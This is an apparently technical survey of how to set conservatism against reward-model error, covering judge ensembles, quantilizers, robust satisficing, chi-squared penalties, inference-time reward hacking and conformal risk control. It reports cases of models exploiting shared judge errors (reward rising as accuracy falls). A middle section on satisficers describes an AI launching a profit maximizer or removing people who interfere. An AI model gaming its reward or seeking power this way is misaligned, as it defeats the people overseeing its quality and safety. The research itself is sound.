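With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are only as good as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is better than two independent ones. Afrin and Shihab also bound how far the average score can overstate the quality of the answer that best-of-n selects. If extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v ln n), leaving aside any constant offset, where v is the variance above. For n = 1,000, this limit is 3.7 standard deviations of a single judge's error with one judge, 2.8 with ten and 2.6 with infinitely many, and most of the reduction comes from the first few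 judges.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of this in training. A language model learned to solve grade-school math problems, with its solutions judged by itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward was the average, across the four evaluators, of the log probability of answering "Yes" when judging a solution. This reward was smoother than one from a single evaluator, and accuracy rose at first, but with further training accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The experiment shows that models from different developers can share exploitable errors. It did not test whether the minimum or a variance penalty would have done better than the average.

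The minimum and the variance penalty depend on disagreement among the reward models, and errors that all the models share produce no disagreement. In the running example, if every reward model overrates the thin slice of harmful outputs equally, all three ways of combining their scores still put that slice at the top. Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer cannot detect such errors from the scores alone. If every judge overrates confident-sounding answers by the same amount, the scores are identical to those that accurate judges would give if confident answers really were better by that amount.

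A more varied ensemble can reduce the overlap between its members' failures. Afrin and Shihab cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that reward models made better ensembles when they already differed before preference fine-tuning than when they differed only in the fine-tuning. Even the better ensembles had failures that every member shared.

To measure the error that all the judges share, a developer needs an outside measurement of quality. The developer subtracts this measurement from every judge's score, and so cannot distinguish noise in it from a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measurements with independent errors solve this problem, because their separate noise drops out when the developer compares the judges' apparent errors under one with those under the other. They consider the method most credible when the two measurements work in different ways, such as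 an exact checker and a separate AI judge, and less credible when both are closely related language models.

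## Choosing to meet a target

In the rules described so far, the developer states how large or how likely the proxy's error might be and derives a setting from that. A developer can instead start from the result they need and look for the setting that still delivers it when the proxy is badly wrong.

The economist Herbert Simon proposed in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that people often look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. He named this satisficing the following year. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer above that. A chess player might look for a move that leads to a clearly won position and play it without checking for a better one. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. The next sixteen moves allowed about 10²⁴ variations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100.

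The obvious objection is that a seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. There are three different reasons to stop at "good enough" anyway.

One reason to settle for meeting a target is that searching takes time and computation. Offers for a house arrive one at a time, and nobody can compare 10²⁴ lines of play in chess. This was Simon's main concern, and it also applies to a developer who stops at 50 draws because more would cost too much. But this reason would no longer apply if computing power were free.

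The target may also be all that anyone wants. Simon noted that if the value of extra money falls off quickly, treating every price as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory is a fair approximation. Someone sent to buy ten pieces of fruit gains nothing by coming home with forty. In such cases, going past the target is pointless but not necessarily harmful.

The remaining reason is that pursuing a higher score can make the result worse, because the highest scores may be the ones most inflated by error. This would be true even if searching took no time or resources and the developer valued every improvement. Of the three reasons, only this one is relevant to how conservative a setting should be.

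### The setting that tolerates the largest error

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, distinguish their case for satisficing from Simon's in a similar way. Simon was concerned with people's limited ability to process information, whereas they are concerned with information that nobody has. Their example is a student choosing a college mainly for its field biology. The student can rate each college, but the ratings may be wrong in ways to which nobody can assign probabilities. They advise the student to decide what would be satisfactory and pick the college that would remain so under the widest range of errors, a comparison that requires no probabilities. If Brown has three field biologists and Swarthmore has one, Brown can lose two and still be a reasonable choice.

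Robust satisficing means choosing the option that can tolerate the largest error and still meet the target. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed its formal version, information-gap decision theory (info-gap). In info-gap, an option's robustness is the largest error at which it still meets the target, whatever form an error of that size takes.

In the running example, the error is the hidden cost k, and a q-quantilizer guarantees an average true value of 1 − q/2 − k/q. This is at least the target τ as long as

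k ≤ q(1 − τ) − q²/2.

For a target of 0.7, the limits are as follows.

| q | Average proxy | Largest k at which the target is still guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.045 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0 |

The best choice is always q = 1 − τ, which tolerates a hidden cost of up to (1 − τ)²/2. For a target of τ = 0.7, this gives q = 0.3 and a tolerance of 0.045. Best-of-n tolerates at most 0.027 for the same target, which it reaches with five draws.

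The developer can run this quantilizer the way Simon's seller handles offers, by drawing outputs from the reference policy one at a time and releasing the first that scores at least 0.7. This takes 3.3 draws on average. The released output is a random member of the top 30%, as quantilization requires. As under the worst-case rule, the lowest score the developer accepts equals the average true value they want to guarantee.

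The target is a floor, not a forecast. If the proxy turns out to be right, the developer who asked for 0.7 gets 0.85.

When all the harm is at the top of the ranking, q = 0.3 meets the target whenever any other quantilizer would, so it is the setting most likely to succeed, whatever probabilities the developer assigns to k. If the harm may instead be unrelated to the score, the choice depends on how likely each possibility is, because with unrelated harm q = 0.1 meets the target for any k up to 0.25, while q = 0.3 does so only up to 0.15. *Tough enough?* (2022), a philosophical assessment of robust satisficing in long-term policy, asks whether robust satisficing is plausible only because people tacitly rely on probabilities they claim not to have. In the running example, the developer would need those probabilities only if unsure where the harm lies.

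### Missing the target slowly

Info-gap robustness depends on when an option first misses the target, and not on how badly it misses after that. In operations research, Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, proposed a criterion that does take this into account. The decision maker again sets a target, but then minimizes fragility, which is the rate at which the shortfall can grow as the error grows. In the running example, the developer looks for the setting with the smallest φ for which

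average true value ≥ τ − φk, for every possible k.

If k has no upper limit, φ equals 1/q for any quantilizer whose average proxy score is at least τ. The developer therefore wants the largest q that qualifies, which is 2(1 − τ). With a target of 0.7, q is 0.6, twice the info-gap answer.

| Hidden cost k | Guarantee at q = 0.3 (info-gap) | Guarantee at q = 0.6 (least fragile) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
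| 0.045 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

The info-gap setting (q = 0.3) starts with a margin above the target but loses it quickly as hidden harm increases. The least fragile setting (q = 0.6) has no margin, so any hidden harm at the top of the ranking causes a miss, but its guarantee falls half as fast. A developer who must meet a fixed requirement has reason to prefer the info-gap setting, and one who can accept a small shortfall but not a large one has reason to prefer the least fragile setting. Both methods are called robust satisficing, so anyone who borrows a setting needs to know which method produced it.

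### Whether this is the worst-case rule renamed

A developer who sets a target of 0.6 and follows info-gap chooses q = 0.4, which tolerates a hidden cost of 0.08. A developer who follows maximin and assumes k = 0.08 also chooses q = 0.4, with a guarantee of 0.6. Every target corresponds to a value of k in this way.

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has argued for years that this is no coincidence. In *A Classical Decision Theoretic Perspective on Worst-Case Analysis*, Sniedovich (2011) calls info-gap's robustness model "a Maximin model in disguise". The model can be written as a game in which the developer chooses both q and an error size k, and an opponent then decides where to put the harm. The developer's payoff is k if the target is met and zero if it is missed. The pair with the highest minimum payoff contains the most robust q.

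Researchers have since proved similar results for the fragility version. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, show that under certain convexity conditions at least one of the least fragile decisions is also a worst-case decision for some size of error. Wang, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing*, find that the two approaches have the same family of solutions for a common measure of distance between distributions. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) proves that in the design of selling mechanisms, each revenue target has a matching error size and vice versa.

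Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, add that a decision's fragility equals the rate at which the guarantee falls as protection increases in the matching worst-case problem. At q = 0.6, the fragility is 1.67 and the matching hidden cost is 0.18. Guarding against a hidden cost of 0.19 instead would lower the guarantee by about 0.017.

The convexity conditions matter when a developer has only a few options. Suppose three saved copies of a model have worst-case true values of 0.90 − 5k, 0.70 − 3k and 0.68 − k. With a target of 0.7, the third copy misses the target even if the proxy is perfect, and the second is less fragile than the first. But the second copy never has the best worst case, because the first beats it when k is below 0.055 and the third beats it when k is higher. Minimizing fragility can therefore select a copy that maximizing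 the worst case would not select at any value of k.

Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, but a restatement can still be useful if it replaces a hard question with an easier one. Schwartz and colleagues call minimax "a kind of cousin" of their rule and object that people sometimes cannot say what the worst outcome is. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) likewise says that choosing a meaningful error size is difficult in practice. Zhao and colleagues point out that organizations often already have a target, such as a budget or a benchmark to beat.

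In the running example, a developer has little basis for estimating the hidden cost k, but can estimate the average quality a product needs by looking at the product it replaces. If that target is 0.7, the calculation shows that the best setting tolerates a k of up to 0.045. The developer then has to judge whether the real k could be higher. This is still a judgment about the proxy's error, but it is easier than naming a bound from nothing. A developer who skips it has no reason to expect the setting to meet the target. One who thinks k could be 0.06 should lower the target to about 0.65.

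The target also has to be in units of true value. A score of 0.7 from a reward model means little until people have rated some outputs with scores near 0.7. This is feasible in the running example because 30% of the reference policy's outputs score at least that high.

Several studies report that satisficing performs better than worst-case optimization. Long, Sim and Zhou found that it improved results on new data in a portfolio problem and a production-planning problem. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites tests on well-known datasets in which satisficing generally did better when researchers chose both the target and the error size by cross-validation, which compares several values on held-out data. But where the two approaches have the same solutions, they perform equally well at their best settings, and Wang and colleagues conclude that any differences then come from how people choose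 the parameter. Cross-validation also requires held-out cases with known outcomes, which a portfolio manager has but a developer who cannot observe true value lacks. The results are therefore weak evidence that targets lead to better conservatism settings.

Sniedovich (2010) makes another, more damaging charge, that info-gap is inherently local. The analysis starts from a best estimate and considers increasingly large errors until the target is no longer met, so it ignores everything farther away. Yet its advocates recommend it for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be very far off. In the running example, the estimate is that the proxy has no hidden cost. Info-gap favors q = 0.3 because that setting meets the target until k reaches 0.045. If k is 0.2, the guarantee at q = 0.3 is only 0.18, about half what q = 0.6 would give.

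*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) quotes the philosopher Jan Sprenger, who adds that the answer depends on how the analyst measures error, so a different measure can reverse the advice. Suppose the developer measures the proxy's error by the most harm any single output can do instead of the average harm k. Then, as in Carey's case of capped harm, the developer should take the highest-scoring output, which meets a target of 0.7 as long as no output does more than 0.3 of harm. A developer who knows only the target therefore can't tell whether to set q = 0.3 or maximize fully.

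### Satisficers that build maximizers

In the approaches above, a person sets the target and then chooses a number. Some researchers have considered building the AI system as a satisficer, which accepts any plan it expects to reach the target. They hope that a system that gains nothing from extreme results will not look for extreme plans.

MIRI describes the obvious objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer. Suppose a system has to earn a retirement fund at least $1 million. It could write and run a second program that makes as much money as possible by any means. This plan would probably meet the target, and the target doesn't restrict how the system reaches it, so the system has no reason to reject the plan.

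A satisficer can also become a maximizer without building anything. If its designers tell it to be as sure as possible of reaching $1 million, it maximizes a probability, which it can always raise slightly by gaining more money and influence or by removing people who might interfere. Robust satisficing has the same weakness when an AI system applies it. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their rule still maximizes confidence in a good enough outcome. Maximizing confidence is harmless when a developer compares six values of q, but it may not be when a very capable system searches every available plan for the most robust one.

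Quantilizers may avoid the problem because they do not accept just any plan that scores well. MIRI argues that a maximizer may be an effective way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. If people doing the same job would launch an unrestricted profit-maximizing program once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most once in 100,000, however high the plan scores.

MIRI says only that quantilization can "potentially" avoid the objection, and stresses that much depends on the choice of reference policy. For example, software engineers run optimization programs as part of their ordinary work, so a quantilizer modeled on them might often hand a task to an optimizer. Small risks also add up, since a risk of one in 100,000 per decision becomes nearly one in ten over 10,000 independent decisions.

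### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and several colleagues have tried to design agents that do not maximize at any stage of choosing their actions. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives an algorithm for such an agent. The user specifies an aspiration, which is a range of acceptable values for the expected total of some measured quantity. Because the range has an upper limit, an agent asked for a 90% to 95% chance of success, for example, has no reason to keep pursuing certainty.

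The agent needs a model of its environment to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each situation and after each action. Suppose that at the start it could achieve any expected total from 0 to 10, and the user asks for 4 to 6. The agent then proceeds as follows.

1. It picks a candidate action freely. Suppose the totals achievable after this action run from 5 to 10.
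2. It moves the aspiration just far enough to fit that range, which gives 5 to 7.
3. Because this is higher than the user asked for, it picks a second action to compensate. If the totals achievable after that action run from 0 to 4, the aspiration moves down to 2 to 4.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that bring the average back to the original aspiration. Here it takes the first action two times in three, since two-thirds of 5 to 7 plus one-third of 2 to 4 is exactly 4 to 6.
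5. It carries out the chosen action and remembers the aspiration that goes with it.

The agent then has to pass the aspiration on to whatever situation follows. Suppose it took the first action, which earned nothing immediately and was equally likely to lead to a situation with achievable totals of 4 to 8 or one with totals of 6 to 12. The center of its aspiration, 6, is a fifth of the way from 5 to 10, so the agent places the new center a fifth of the way along the new range, at 4.8 or 7.2. It narrows the aspiration if it doesn't fit within that range. The new aspiration is 4 to 5.6 in the first situation and 6.2 to 8.2 in the second. These average 5.1 to 6.9, within the 5 to 7 the agent had to achieve. By repeating these steps, the agent guarantees that its expected total falls in the range the user specified, provided its model of the environment is correct.

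The full algorithm handles several quantities at once. For example, a shopper might ask for ten apples or oranges, in any combination, for at most one euro each. This defines a set of acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and cost. The agent never combines these quantities into a single score. To keep the geometry manageable, it uses mixtures of reference policies, with one more policy than there are quantities.

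Many actions are compatible with an aspiration, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions with predictable results, or actions similar to those of a default policy learned from people. They also propose avoiding situations from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, whether through a malfunction or on purpose. When each action has only one possible outcome, they measure this potential unpredictability by the natural logarithm of the number of possible futures, so a situation with eight scores 2.1 and one with two scores 0.7. They advise against maximizing any of these criteria, since that would bring back the problems of maximization, and suggest making the preferred actions more probable without always choosing them.

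The agent can be given an ordinary satisficing goal, such as a total of at least 8 when the most it can achieve is 10. It may still stop short of the maximum in later situations, because the aspiration often narrows as the agent carries it from one situation to the next.

The evidence so far concerns whether the method is practical. Dima and colleagues tested only the method's search for reference policies, using randomly generated decision trees with two actions at each step. The number of attempts the search needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities, which suggests that the method could scale. They also mention preliminary results for a single quantity, which suggest that an agent could learn the necessary values by reinforcement learning instead of calculating them. None of these experiments tested whether the agents avoid overoptimization.

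An aspiration may not prevent this without the additional criteria. In the running example, suppose a developer asks for an average proxy score of 0.7. A quantilizer with q = 0.6 meets this target exactly, and so does a policy that produces the highest-scoring output 70% of the time and the lowest-scoring output the rest of the time. If k = 0.02 and the harm lies in the top 0.1% of outputs, the quantilizer has an average true value of 0.67, while the other policy does an average harm of 14. Because both policies fulfill the aspiration, any protection comes from the criteria the agent uses to choose between them, such as similarity to a default policy.

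### Where the target should come from

Simon showed that a seller with full information would set each day's acceptance price at the amount they could expect to get by refusing and continuing to sell in the best way. By the same logic, a developer's target should reflect the value of the alternative to releasing the optimized system, such as keeping the current model or paying people to do the work. Law or engineering standards sometimes set the target instead.

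Beating the reference policy is too weak a target to determine a useful setting. In the running example, a quantilizer is sure to beat the reference policy as long as k is less than q/2, so the most robust setting is q just below 1, where the improvement is close to zero. The developer therefore has to specify a margin. For a margin of 0.1, the best setting is about q = 0.55, which tolerates a hidden cost of 0.15. For a margin of 0.2, the best setting is about q = 0.37, and the tolerance falls to 0.07.

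Kurtz and van Parys regard the target as arbitrary and propose a rule that doesn't need one. For each size of error in a range, they compare a decision's worst case with the best worst case achievable if that size were known in advance. They then choose the decision that makes the largest gap as small as possible. If k is between 0 and 0.08, this rule gives q = 0.2, the same answer as minimax regret, with a gap of at most 0.10. The developer no longer needs a target but must again supply an upper limit on k.

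Setting the target too high removes the protection that satisficing is supposed to provide, as the running example shows.

| Target τ | Most robust q | Tolerated k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |

Each time the developer halves the distance between the target and the top score, the tolerated error falls by three-quarters. A target of 0.99 requires coming close to maximizing the proxy, which is safe only if the proxy is almost perfect. No setting meets a target above 1, even if the proxy has no error. Zhao and colleagues describe corresponding limits for their method, in which a target that is too strict has no solution. If a target is loose enough for some decision to meet it in every possible case, its fragility is zero, and the method gives no reason to choose among the decisions that always meet it.

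Simon expected people to correct badly chosen targets through experience, raising them when satisfactory options are easy to find and lowering them when they are hard to find. A seller who doesn't know what offers to expect can start with a high price and lower it until someone pays. This works because the seller sees real offers of money. If a developer adjusts the target using proxy scores instead, high scores may be easy to find because the proxy is easy to exploit. Raising the target would then lead the developer toward the outputs whose scores are most likely to be wrong. The developer should therefore raise the target only when evidence other than the proxy, such as careful ratings of the outputs that passed, shows that true value has kept pace with the scores.

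## Can the proxy's error be measured well enough to fix the setting?

Every rule so far depends on a number that describes the proxy's error, such as the size of a hidden harm, a probability or a correlation. Even a developer who starts from a target has to judge whether the error is small enough for the chosen setting to meet that target. Without a gold model, the developer can still pay experts to judge a few hundred or a few thousand outputs carefully. If those judgments measured the error well, the developer could mostly calculate the setting, and the choice between worst-case and Bayesian rules would matter much less.

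### From ratings to a value of q

The quantilizer guarantee needs an upper limit on the hidden cost k. A developer can estimate k by drawing outputs from the reference policy, asking experts to rate them, and averaging the amounts by which the proxy overrates them, with underrated outputs counted as zero. Counting them as zero prevents unseen benefits from hiding unseen harms, the difficulty Carey found. The sample average may still be too low by chance, so the developer adds a margin that shrinks as the number of ratings grows. The average plus this margin is a generalization bound, which limits, with a stated confidence, the average across all outputs of the kind the developer sampled.

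Suppose the sample average is 0.01 and the proxy cannot overrate any output by more than 1. A standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities then gives these limits at 95% confidence. The last two columns apply them to the running example, where the best q is √(2k).

| Ratings | Upper limit on k | q | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
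| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

If the developer knew that k was exactly 0.01, q would be 0.14 and the guarantee would be 0.86, so 1,000 ratings bring the guarantee most of the way to 0.86.

Much of this precision comes from the assumption about the largest possible error. In one version of the running example, one output in a thousand does a harm of 20. If the developer allows for errors of that size, the same 1,000 ratings limit k only to about 0.09, and q rises to 0.43. The developer cannot tell from the ratings which assumption is right, because they may include none of these harmful outputs.

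### Squared error and coverage

A developer can also measure the proxy's mean squared error, ε², on the reference policy's outputs. Huang and colleagues show how to turn this into a chi-squared penalty using a second number they call coverage.

The developer chooses a comparison policy they would like to match. Coverage, C, is that policy's average probability ratio, which equals 1 plus its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly one time in four, and the comparison policy is the same model restricted to its correct answers. Each correct answer is four times as probable as under the reference policy, so C = 4. A high C means the reference policy seldom produces the outputs the developer wants.

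Regret here is the shortfall in true value from the comparison policy. No selection method can guarantee a regret much below √(C·ε²), the limit that Huang and colleagues proved, but their own method reaches it, apart from a constant factor. It maximizes

average proxy − (γ/2) × chi-squared divergence,

where γ is the weight on the penalty. The best policy gives zero probability to outputs that score below a cutoff. Above the cutoff, it multiplies each output's reference probability by (score − cutoff)/γ. To run it, the developer draws a batch of outputs to calculate the cutoff, then goes through further draws, accepting each with a probability proportional to that multiplier, and releases the first one accepted.

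Ignoring constants, the regret is at most

√C·ε + γC + ε²/γ.

The middle term is the loss from staying too close to the reference policy, and the last is the loss from trusting the proxy's errors. These two terms are equal when γ = ε/√C, and all three terms then equal √(C·ε²). With C = 4 and ε = 0.05, on a scale where true value runs from 0 to 1, γ is 0.025 and the regret is about 0.1. In the running example, this penalty removes every output that scores below 0.78 and makes the highest-scoring output about nine times as probable as before.

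Best-of-n has only one number for two jobs. A larger n makes it more likely that a good output is among the draws, but also that a badly overrated one is. Again ignoring constants, its regret is at most

C·ln(1/ε)/n + √n·ε.

With the same figures, the two terms balance near n = 39, where each is about 0.31. At n = 400 the second term alone is 1, the whole range of true value, so the guarantee is empty. With the chi-squared method, extra draws only make the calculated cutoff more accurate.

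A better reward model also helps best-of-n less than it helps the chi-squared method. Cutting ε to a quarter lowers regret from 0.1 to 0.025 for the chi-squared method, but only from 0.31 to 0.14 for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which best-of-n does this badly, so the gap does not come from a loose proof. Best-of-n has a much better guarantee when the comparison policy raises no output's probability by a factor much larger than the average, as when that policy is the model restricted to its correct answers. About 12 draws then give a regret near 0.17.

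The experiments covered grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder competition mathematics (MATH), and mathematics and chemistry questions from a general-knowledge test (MMLU). The table gives some results for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, as percentage improvements in accuracy over the model without selection. Best-of-n used 8,192 draws.

| Task and reward model | Best-of-n | Chi-squared method |
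|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, smallest reward model | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| GSM8K, largest reward model | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |
| MMLU, second-smallest reward model | 7.6 ± 6.1 | 14.3 ± 5.2 |
| MATH, second-largest reward model | 41.7 ± 4.4 | 41.5 ± 4.3 |

The chi-squared method prevented the loss where the reward model was poor and made little difference where it was good. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because each answer was simply right or wrong, the case where their theory predicts best-of-n does nearly as well.

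However, these results used the best γ for each test, which the researchers could identify because they had the answers. The experiments therefore don't show whether a developer could calculate γ from a measured error. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that C and ε may be unknown. In the example, misestimating ε by a factor of four in either direction raises the largest of the three terms from 0.1 to 0.4.

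Coverage, C, is harder to estimate than ε, because the developer would have to know which outputs are best and how often the reference policy produces them. But the bound holds for every comparison policy at once, so a developer can choose C instead of measuring it, by deciding how much improvement over the reference policy to try for, as with a satisficing target. With γ = 0.025, the regret is small against any policy with C = 4 or less. Against a policy with C = 100, the middle term is 2.5, so the bound guarantees nothing.

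### Finding the peak from one calibration set

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) estimates where the true-value curve peaks instead of bounding the error. Its method, HedgeTune, needs one set of outputs with both proxy scores and true scores. The developer converts each proxy score to a percentile u and records the true score r(u) at each percentile. Best-of-n selects percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), so the developer can calculate the average true value for any n from this one record, without running best-of-n.

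HedgeTune finds the n at which the curve is level. This is where the average of

r(u) × (1/n + ln u)

over the outputs that best-of-n selects is zero. The factor in brackets is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it, because raising n takes probability from the outputs below that point and gives it to those above. At n = 10 the dividing point is the 90th percentile. If the outputs above it are better on average than those losing probability, a larger n helps, and if they are worse, it hurts.

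The search is simple if the curve has at most one turning point. It does if r(u) itself turns at most once, for instance if quality improves with the score up to some percentile and declines after it. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Their proof relies on a result about averaging a fixed function, but the function they average changes with n. For example, if r(u) = u − 1.894u² + 1.047u³, which stays between 0 and 0.17, average true value rises from 0.130 at n = 1 to 0.138 at n = 2, falls to 0.135 at n = 6, then rises to 0.141 at n = 20 and approaches 0.153 as n grows. A developer should therefore plot r(u) before relying on the search, and check that the level point it finds is a peak and not a trough.

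In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the highest-scoring ones. They tuned a softer version of best-of-n that draws n outputs and picks one at random, favoring higher scores by an adjustable amount. Even when the proxy was misleading only for the top 5%, the tuned version achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. A more realistic test used a gold model and small proxy reward models, as Gao and colleagues had. When overoptimization occurred, tuning found the peak in true reward, but when the proxy conflicted with true value throughout, the best setting was the reference policy itself.

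The second test used about ten million true scores, one for each of 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. A model produced these scores, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest that developers could likewise use a stronger AI judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. That makes tuning affordable, but it finds the setting that maximizes the judge's score, which may allow more optimization than the setting that maximizes true value.

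Human ratings avoid this substitution but provide a far smaller sample. If the top-ranked 0.1% of outputs in the running example each do a harm of 20, the best n is 6, which gives a true value of 0.74. A developer who rates 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful ones. True value would then appear to rise all the way to the top score, and the developer would calculate that n should be raised without limit. As n increased, true value would approach −19.

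### Certifying a setting

A developer may not need the best setting if they can certify that a given one is acceptable. A statistical method introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) does this for a family of decision rules ordered by what *NL2RCtrl* (2026) calls a "conservativeness parameter". The developer defines a loss for each case, such as 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, and a tolerance α for the average loss. They then calculate the loss of each setting on n calibration cases and choose the least cautious one for which

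[n/(n + 1)] × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss. The second term treats the next, unseen case as if it will go as badly as possible. With 200 calibration cases and a tolerance of 5%, a setting passes if it produces at most nine harmful answers.

The guarantee holds for small samples and needs no model of how the proxy fails, but the next case must come from the same source as the calibration cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over both the next case and the random draw of the calibration sample. A particular sample can therefore lead to a setting whose real loss is above α.

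The original theorem also assumes that more caution never increases the loss on any individual case. Conservatism settings don't always satisfy this assumption. For example, reducing n from ten to five may discard the only good answer to a question and leave a harmful one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extend the method to such cases, the second by adding an error term to the guarantee.

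Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, apply the same idea directly to the distance from a reference policy. They observe that users know what risk is acceptable, but training methods require a divergence budget or a penalty weight, so users have to find by trial and error which setting matches that risk. Their method translates the acceptable risk into a setting.

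The method starts from a safe policy, whose risk is already within the tolerance, and an optimized policy of unknown risk. It limits the optimized policy's probability for each output to at most a cap times the safe policy's probability, then rescales. Because the developer knows both probabilities for each output, they can estimate the capped policy's risk using data from the safe policy. An output that the capped policy would produce five times as often as the safe policy counts five times in the estimate. The method raises the cap in steps from the most cautious value and keeps the last one before the estimated risk, including an allowance for the next output, exceeds α.

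Prinster and colleagues designed this search to avoid a version of the optimizer's curse. If a developer estimates the risk of many policies and deploys the most aggressive one that looks safe, the choice is biased toward policies whose risk was underestimated. For example, if 20 unsafe policies each had an independent 5% chance of passing a test, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

The allowance for the next output limits what a small sample can certify. Suppose experts find no harm in 1,000 outputs from the safe policy, and the capped policy makes some outputs ten times as probable. The next output could be one of those, which would give it about 10/1,010 of the total weight. The developer can therefore certify a harm rate of 1% but no lower. Certifying a rate of one in 10,000 at the same cap would take about 100,000 harmless outputs.

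In a test modeled on the design of biological molecules, more than 80% of the sequences proposed by the uncontrolled optimizer soon violated the constraints. The method kept violations near the chosen level. With tolerances above 60%, it found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled optimizer, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. A program could check each sequence in this test, but a chatbot developer would have to pay for each judgment. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which Prinster and colleagues could only approximate. It includes an extra term for how much the chosen cap would change if one calibration case were different.

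### A rule that a planner can check for itself

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied simulated robots that choose actions by searching against a learned reward model. At each step, the planner starts with a plan from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, makes 256 noisy variations of it, and scores them. It then carries out the first action of their weighted average. A temperature λ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores, and a lower temperature means a harder search.

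Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward model's error across these candidate plans. An error common to all of them doesn't matter, because it changes no weights. Bakshi and Bose prove that

true gain ≥ proxy gain − σ × √(chi-squared divergence),

where the gains are relative to weighting all the plans equally. The setting with the best guarantee uses the same kind of weights as Huang and colleagues' method, at the temperature where

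λ × √(chi-squared divergence) = σ.

The planner can calculate the divergence from its own weights, so it can use σ to adjust λ at every step until the two sides match. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no search is guaranteed to produce a gain, and the planner weights all plans equally. In the running example, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.29. With σ = 0.1, the rule gives λ = 0.06, removes outputs scoring below 0.66, and guarantees an improvement of 0.22 over imitation.

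To estimate σ, someone picks the better plan in each of 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates. If the reward model's scores match a share c of these choices, and scores and true values are jointly normal, the correlation between scores and true values is sin(π(c − ½)). At 75% agreement, the correlation is 0.71 and σ is 0.71 times the standard deviation of the scores. Liu and colleagues had no principled method for choosing this correlation, and these comparisons provide a way to estimate it. The estimate is rough because sampling error with 100 pairs gives the correlation a 95% range of about 0.50 to 0.87.

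The pairs have to come from the planner's own candidates, because accuracy on held-out labels, the usual check of a reward model, did not show how well the model scored those candidates. One reward model agreed with 88% of held-out labels for a drawer-opening task, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true value across the plans the planner was considering. A model trained on careful human labels had the best held-out accuracy in the study, 97%, but a hard search against it opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, while the imitation policy opened it every time. Disagreement within an ensemble also underestimated σ, by a factor of up to 2.8, because the members shared mistakes.

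The table shows average true return under each approach. In the calibrated column, a simulator ranked the 100 pairs by their actual returns.

| Task | Imitation policy | Equal weights | Hard search | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 852 | 504 | 840 |
| Drawer, human labels | 898 | 852 | 216 | 852 |
| Sliding a plate | 1,111 | 1,051 | 436 | 959 |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 412 | 233 | 262 | 357 |
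| Hopping (Hopper) | 502 | 418 | 356 | 539 |

The rule prevented the collapses, and the robot completed the drawer and plate tasks in every run. But the rule beat the imitation policy only in Hopper, where Carey's quantilizers also did best. In the window-opening task, hard search did no damage, and the rule lost some of the benefit by limiting it. The planner could use the measured error to decide when to stop searching, but the results were seldom better than with no search at all.

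A deployed robot would need a person to rank the pairs. When one author ranked them for a reward model trained on that author's labels, the rule gave the model too much weight, and the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it succeeded in all 10. The calculation cannot detect a mistake that the person and the reward model share. Correcting for the many pairs the first author had called ties also raised the success rate to 10 of 10, so part of the problem was statistical.

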